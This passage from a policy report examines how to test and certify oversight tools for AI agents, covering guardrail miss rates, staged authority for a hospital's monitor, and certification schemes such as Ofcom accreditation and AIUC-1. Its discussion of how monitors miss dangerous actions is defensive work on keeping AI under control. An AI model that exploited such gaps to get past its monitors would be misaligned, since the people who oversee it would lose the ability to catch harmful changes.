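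Testing a tool can cost almost nothing. The software company Red Hat tested two guardrails on a laptop, one in about a minute and the other in just under three. The simple pattern-matching guardrail missed 83% of the bad prompts and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. The small AI classifier missed 18% and had a false alarm rate of about 2%. But Red Hat used public prompts, which can make a guardrail look more accurate than it is.

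Writing new cases costs much more. If a specialist needs one to four hours to write and check each case, 300 cases will take 300 to 1,200 hours, or $30,000 to $120,000 at $100 an hour. Five people could finish in about two to six weeks. With a month of silent running and some time for analysis, a first validation might take two to three months. These are rough assumptions, and subtle cases such as sabotaged research would take far longer. Later tests should be cheaper because the hospital can reuse many of the cases, provided they stay hidden.

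A shorter test gives firms less reason to skip it. In the two-firm game, launching first was worth 20, and a firm bore 10 of the harm from an untested tool. If 20 is the value of a year's head start, and a shorter head start is worth proportionately less, a firm would prefer to wait for any test that took less than six months.

Firms may still resist paying to test a tool. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring AI systems after release, and one workshop participant said customers had no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. This testimony is about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show how often competition stops a firm from testing an oversight tool.

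### Letting a tool's authority grow

A firm doesn't have to keep a tool switched off until it has finished every test. It can start using the tool at once and give it more authority as the evidence improves. The hospital might set these stages:

| What the monitor may do | Evidence the hospital needs first |
|---|---|
| Record what it would have blocked | A check that it keeps patients' data secure |
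| Send alarms to staff, who still approve every change | A false alarm rate that staff can cope with |
| Approve changes that staff can easily undo | No misses in 59 planted cases, and a lower miss rate than the staff have |
| Approve changes that could harm a patient | No misses in 299 planted cases, a successful live trial, and monthly tests from then on |

The numbers are only examples. A miss rate of 1% could be far too high if a single miss might kill someone.

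The FDA is considering a similar idea for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Its proposed framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach but warns that a poorly calibrated version could delay patients' access to useful tools.

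Staged adoption answers much of the objection that testing takes too long, because the hospital collects data from the first day and gets some protection soon afterwards. Some competitive pressure remains, because the agent can't work unattended until the third stage and a rival that skips the tests can still launch first. Managers may also want to move the monitor up a stage on schedule, whatever the results. Writing down the requirements beforehand makes that harder, as does a rule that moves the monitor back a stage if it fails a monthly test.

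## Certification schemes and what makes a certificate informative

A firm that tests its monitor can lose business to a rival that doesn't, and every other buyer of that monitor has to repeat much of the work. Certification could help with both problems, because one tester could measure a tool's error rate for all its buyers, and a regulator could require every firm to use a certified tool. This works only if the certificate states how often the tool is wrong, and most certificates leave that out.

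### Procedures, designs and error rates

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a company hires a certification body, whose auditors check that the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A guardrail company could earn the certificate even if its product missed half of all attacks, provided it had a sound procedure for deciding what to sell.

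Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. The seller pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against a document that lists its security functions and the threats it should resist. The scheme has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the design, documents and testing more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that attacks succeed less often. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate at the fourth level in October 2002. The evaluation assumed a well-managed system whose users weren't hostile. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate accurately described what the laboratory had examined, but buyers couldn't learn from it how the product would cope with a worm.

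A performance certificate would state how many of the bad cases in a test a particular version of a tool missed at a particular threshold, and how many of the harmless ones it flagged. With those numbers, a hospital can estimate how many dangerous changes a monitor will miss and compare the monitor with the staff it would replace. The hospital can't do either with a certificate for good procedures or careful design.

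The other two kinds are still worth having, because a test of the current version doesn't show whether the seller will check later updates. The faulty file that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 reached customers because of the way CrowdStrike released updates, and no measurement of its product's miss rate would have revealed that weakness.

### When the wrong companies want the certificate

TRUSTe sold websites a seal certifying that they followed its privacy rules, but it did little to check applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied more than 500,000 websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests for spam, spyware and similar abuses. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

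SiteAdvisor was itself an oversight tool and made mistakes, but if they were equally common for certified and uncertified sites, they would have narrowed the gap between the two groups, not caused it. The gap also remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, was weak evidence that a site was trustworthy. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recheck more than 1,000 times.

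A certificate can be evidence that a product is poor. Suppose a market has 500 good guardrails and 500 poor ones. Sellers of poor guardrails need the credibility more, so 40% of them apply for a certificate, compared with 20% of sellers of good ones. If every applicant gets one, 200 of the 300 certified guardrails are poor. A buyer would do better to pick an uncertified guardrail, because 400 of those 700 are good.

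Now suppose applicants have to pass a test, and 90% of the good guardrails pass but only 10% of the poor ones. The certifier awards 110 certificates, 90 of them to good guardrails, so 82% of certified guardrails are good. In general,

odds that a certified tool is good = (good tools ÷ poor tools) × (share of good tools that apply ÷ share of poor tools that apply) × (share of good applicants that pass ÷ share of poor applicants that pass)

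In the example this is 1 × ½ × 9, or 4.5 to 1. A certifier has little control over who applies, so the certificate's value depends mainly on the last ratio. If developers of good and poor tools can produce the required paperwork equally easily, that ratio is 1 and a buyer learns nothing from the certificate beyond what they could guess from who applies.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A good test can still produce an unreliable certificate if the tester wants to please the seller. In the 2001 article that applied Akerlof's argument to security products, Ross Anderson also objected to how Common Criteria evaluations are funded. Under an older American scheme, the government carried out evaluations and relied on the results itself, whereas under Common Criteria a seller can look for the most lenient laboratory.

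The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept this system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

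Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore missed about 88% of the violators, or more if they wrongly reported any clean plants. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditing firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so lack of skill doesn't explain the false reports.

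The experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Its approach may also be harder to apply to software than to chimneys. An engineer can remeasure a chimney a week later, whereas a tester can recheck a monitor's misses only by already knowing which cases were bad. Still, the results are a reason for concern about the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did.

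### Ofcom's accuracy standards

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, is setting up a scheme to accredit oversight tools themselves. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can order a social media or search service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content, or content involving child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). For CSEA content, the order can also cover private communications. A tool is accredited if Ofcom, or a body it appoints, finds that it meets minimum accuracy standards approved by a government minister.

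The scheme isn't running yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* reports that by February 2026 Ofcom had issued no orders, because the minister hadn't approved any standards. Ofcom gave its advice in May, and on 4 September the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA* (2026). Ofcom must now build the scheme. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that this would take 6 to 14 months and that each accreditation would take another 4 to 9. If the work started in September, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

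Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) recommends standards that grade the evidence a developer submits but set no maximum error rate. It was a draft that the minister was free to change. For each question, robust evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or misleading evidence earns none. The developer needs 80% of the available points for measuring performance and 40% for each other objective, such as the quality of the test data or resistance to attack. It also needs 60% in each of four broad areas and 60% overall.

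A mark of 80 out of 100 therefore describes the evidence and doesn't mean that the tool is 80% accurate. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives five sample questions about measuring performance. If the final scheme used these five, a developer that had tested its tool's overall performance only on limited data would get 1 out of 5 points for the question on overall performance. Full marks on the other four would bring its total to 21 out of 25, or 84%, which is enough to pass, although a developer with such limited data would probably struggle to get full marks on them.

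Developers must report the false alarm rate, while the miss rate appears only in a list of other measures that Ofcom may expect. This fits one purpose of accreditation, reducing the risk that a tool wrongly flags lawful content. But it means a tool could pass even if it missed much of the abuse it was supposed to find.

Ofcom can reasonably answer that the acceptable error rate depends on the service. Accreditation only makes a tool eligible. Before ordering a particular service to use the tool, Ofcom would consider the tool's false alarm rate and whether independent testing was needed for that service, according to its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026). If Ofcom does those tests well, it could validate the tool for use on that service, but it may decide not to do them.

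Ofcom had considered something closer to a performance certificate. Its *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) proposed either an audit alone or an audit followed by independent tests, in which an assessor would run competing tools on the same data. Ofcom also planned ways to keep the test data current and to avoid data that developers had already used. In May 2026 it advised against making independent tests mandatory for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, as MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports.

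The legal difficulty is serious because few organisations are allowed to hold images of child abuse, and a tester would need a very secure place to store them. The cost looks more manageable. Ofcom's feasibility study estimates that independent tests would add £1.5 million to £5 million over the first four years, and its tables imply as much as £8.8 million if the tests ran on dedicated servers instead of in the cloud. Ofcom expects 110 to 172 applications in that period, so the tests would add about £9,000 to £80,000 per application, which is modest for a tool that might scan the messages of millions of people.

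Britain's National Crime Agency suggested that testing every tool on the same data could build trust. Ofcom replied that even if it told developers which data to use, it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the tests honestly. That is a strong reason to have someone else run the tests, yet the audit Ofcom recommended can rest largely on developers' own results. Developers get full marks for overall performance only if someone independent has verified the results, so the audit encourages outside testing but doesn't require it.

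### AIUC-1 and quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also works on insurance for agents. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for certification, the standard has 51 requirements in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. BSI is one of the firms that offer certification, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a structured audit combined with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Much of the audit concerns procedures, but the adversarial tests at least measure how the agent behaves.

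The certificate lasts a year, with third-party tests every quarter, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. Ofcom's consultants discussed a much longer interval of four years. Anthropic changed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode so often in October and November 2026 that even a quarterly result could have gone out of date within weeks.

| | Ofcom's recommended scheme | AIUC-1 |
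|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Tools that detect terrorist or CSEA content | AI agents, together with their safeguards |
| Who tests | The developer or a tester it hires; Ofcom or its appointee grades the evidence | AIUC runs the technical tests; an auditor reviews the company's controls |
| Who pays | The developer pays to prepare evidence; the study counts assessment as a cost of running the scheme | The company that wants the certificate, which also chooses the auditor |
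| Error rates | The assessor sees them, but the draft doesn't require publication | The certificate alone doesn't give a buyer a miss rate |
| When it lapses | Undecided; consultants discussed four years, or earlier after a major update | After one year |

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and runs the technical tests, so it has a lot of influence over results that nobody else checks. Its interest in insurance may make it more careful, since an insurer loses money when it approves a bad product. A company can also choose which of its agents to submit, and the standard doesn't define what counts as an agent, so a buyer needs to check that the certificate covers the product on offer.

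Testers also learn little about an agent's guardrail by testing the whole agent. If the agent's model resists nearly every attack on its own, as Claude models did in the comparison with Codex, the agent could pass an adversarial test even with a poor guardrail. To measure the guardrail, testers have to send it attacks that would succeed without it and count how many it blocks.

Many business customers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The former head of security at Google Cloud, quoted in Resilient Cyber, wants an equivalent for AI agents. SOC 2 reports can include criteria from other standards, so an accountant could add AIUC-1's requirements, which would then reach buyers who would never look for a separate certificate. But the report would still cover only controls unless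 it also gave the number of attacks in the test and how many succeeded.

### Proposals from 2026

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between procedures and results to argue for independent certification of AI. It applies Akerlof's model to companies that invest in safety but can't prove it to customers. It adds that a company that publishes its weaknesses gives material to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it, while a rival that stays silent avoids this risk. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

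The proposed certificate would rest on independently verified outcomes in real use, including benefits as well as harms, and would cover a monitor as part of the system around it. Relying on outcomes is sensible for a medical chatbot, because it is possible to observe whether patients recover. For a monitor, the most important outcome is what it missed, which real use seldom reveals. An outcome-based certificate would therefore need planted cases too, or it could go to a tool whose failures nobody had found.

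*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would see confidential information and check the companies' safety and security claims. A scale of four AI Assurance Levels would show how far readers can trust the conclusions. The first level corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

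These audits would include the company's internal use of AI, so they could cover the monitors on its own agents. An auditor could test a monitor with planted cases instead of only checking that it was switched on. The proposal is limited to developers of frontier models, so it wouldn't help a bank that buys a guardrail from a start-up. A higher assurance level also doesn't mean a lower miss rate, because an audit could succeed by establishing with great confidence that a monitor misses 40% of bad cases.

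Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also suggest a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Some contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits or insure the companies, but the safeguards would limit what those organisations could gain from being lenient with a client.

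Another proposal would have governments license private verifiers to check AI developers against approved standards. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers an advantage in some lawsuits. Licensing could keep out careless verifiers if the state tested their work, but it would cover monitors only if the standards did. If a certificate for good procedures reduced a firm's liability, the firm could have a reason to adopt an untested tool. Any legal advantage should therefore require that the tool's error rates have been measured.

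Insurers could also reward testing by charging less for tools that do well. They have a reason to care about the results, but they may sell cover without checking what they insure. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) analyses this problem using a model in which a professional firm uses AI and promises to compensate clients if an error gets past its staff. A firm with skilled staff expects to pay less often, so a large promise is good evidence of skill. If an insurer covers most of the promise without examining the firm, a careless firm can make the same promise at the same price.

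The range of contracts over which the promise separates skilled firms from careless ones grows in proportion to

*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *λ* is the insurer's markup and *q* is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the firm is. With $1 million of the firm's own capital, $5 million from the insurer and a markup of 20%, the result is $1 million if the insurer never looks and $4 million if its audit works half the time. Without an audit, the insurer could put in $100 million and the result would still be $1 million.

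Bauer, who works at a compliance firm, presents a theoretical model of staff skill, so applying it to oversight tools is an extension. The reasoning carries over fairly well to a guardrail seller that offers an insured warranty. Bauer also finds that clients no longer need the guarantee if enough of what the insurer learns reaches them. Publishing an oversight tool's test results could therefore replace much of what an insurer provides. Insurers also price only the losses they expect to pay, so the premium won't reflect a missed attack that harms people who can't sue or that nobody ever discovers.

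### A minimum standard for oversight tools

None of these schemes yet gives an ordinary buyer a tool's miss rate and false alarm rate, measured by somebody the seller didn't choose. A minimum standard could do so with six requirements:

1. The certificate names the tool's version, settings and threshold, and the kind of decision that the test supports.
2. The tester uses hidden cases, both bad and harmless, and runs the tool itself.
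3. The certificate gives the number of misses and false alarms, the number of cases and the confidence intervals.
4. A central body assigns the tester at random, pays it from a fund that all sellers contribute to, and has someone else repeat a sample of its tests.
5. The central body publishes every result, including failures.
6. The certificate expires on a fixed date, or sooner if the seller changes the tool in a way that the tester hasn't agreed to in advance.

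A regulator or buyer can set a maximum miss rate for each decision, as the hospital did for each stage of its monitor's authority, and compare it with the rate on the certificate. The standard therefore doesn't need a single limit for every tool.

The first three requirements follow from how the test procedure works, and the fourth from the Gujarat example. Some requirements like these are already in use. NIST runs developers' facial recognition software on images they have never seen, and AIUC-1 certificates expire after a year. The central fund would be the hardest part to set up, because sellers have little reason to pay into it until a regulator or a group of large buyers refuses uncertified tools.

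### Gaming, ageing, cost and false confidence

Sellers would try to game the test, most simply by retaking it until they passed. A tool that misses 1% of bad cases has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires it to catch 299 bad cases out of 299. If its seller could make 20 attempts on fresh cases and advertise only the best result, the tool would have a 64% chance of passing at least once. NIST's limit of one submission every four months would cut this to about 14% a year, and publishing every failure would let buyers see how many attempts the seller had needed.

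A seller could also submit a special version of its tool, or choose settings that nobody would use in practice. The tester should obtain the tool as a customer would and test it with the normal settings. The tester needs a legal right to do this, as NSS Labs' lawsuits with security companies show. Developers will slowly learn what the test contains, so the tester has to keep writing new cases. Sellers could still game such a test, but doing so would take much more effort than writing a persuasive procedure manual.

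Certificates can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Smaller tests between full ones would reduce the problem. Suppose the tester tries 60 new cases that the tool should flag each quarter, and suspends the certificate if the tool misses three or more. A tool that still misses 1% of such cases would be wrongly suspended in about 2% of quarters. If its miss rate had risen to 10%, it would be suspended about 95% of the time. An attack that appears the day after a test could go unnoticed for three months, so a buyer also needs to run its own checks.

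Certification could protect large sellers from small ones. Ofcom's feasibility study left nearly half the companies in the market out of its forecast because it assumed that firms with fewer than about ten employees couldn't manage the application. One respondent to Ofcom feared that accreditation would create an oligopoly, with higher prices and customers unable to switch. Ofcom left out independent testing partly so that cost and complexity wouldn't deter applicants.

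A shared test could cost small firms less than an elaborate audit of their paperwork. If writing 300 cases costs $120,000 and 20 sellers split the bill equally, each pays $6,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a start-up earning $5 million. Running the tests and replacing old cases would add to this, but the fund could charge larger sellers more. A small seller might also gain more from a good result than a famous one, because cautious managers now choose famous products to protect themselves. A scheme is more likely to put small firms at a disadvantage when it gives marks for long records and extensive documentation, which established firms already have.

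The most troubling objection is that a certificate could make buyers less careful. Ofcom says accreditation isn't an endorsement, and it rejected a suggestion from child-protection groups to make accreditation a recognised public mark. Yet developers interviewed by its consultants said their willingness to apply depended on commercial benefits such as greater credibility. Developers that pass will presumably advertise it, and many customers won't read the disclaimer.

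A published miss rate leaves less room for misunderstanding than a badge, but a hospital could still rely on a rate measured on programming agents. The certificate should therefore state in plain words what kinds of cases the tester used and which important ones it left out. Regulators can also limit what a certificate allows. For example, a hospital could use one to skip the seller's basic tests and go straight to a silent run, but a person would still approve every change until the hospital had results from its own records.
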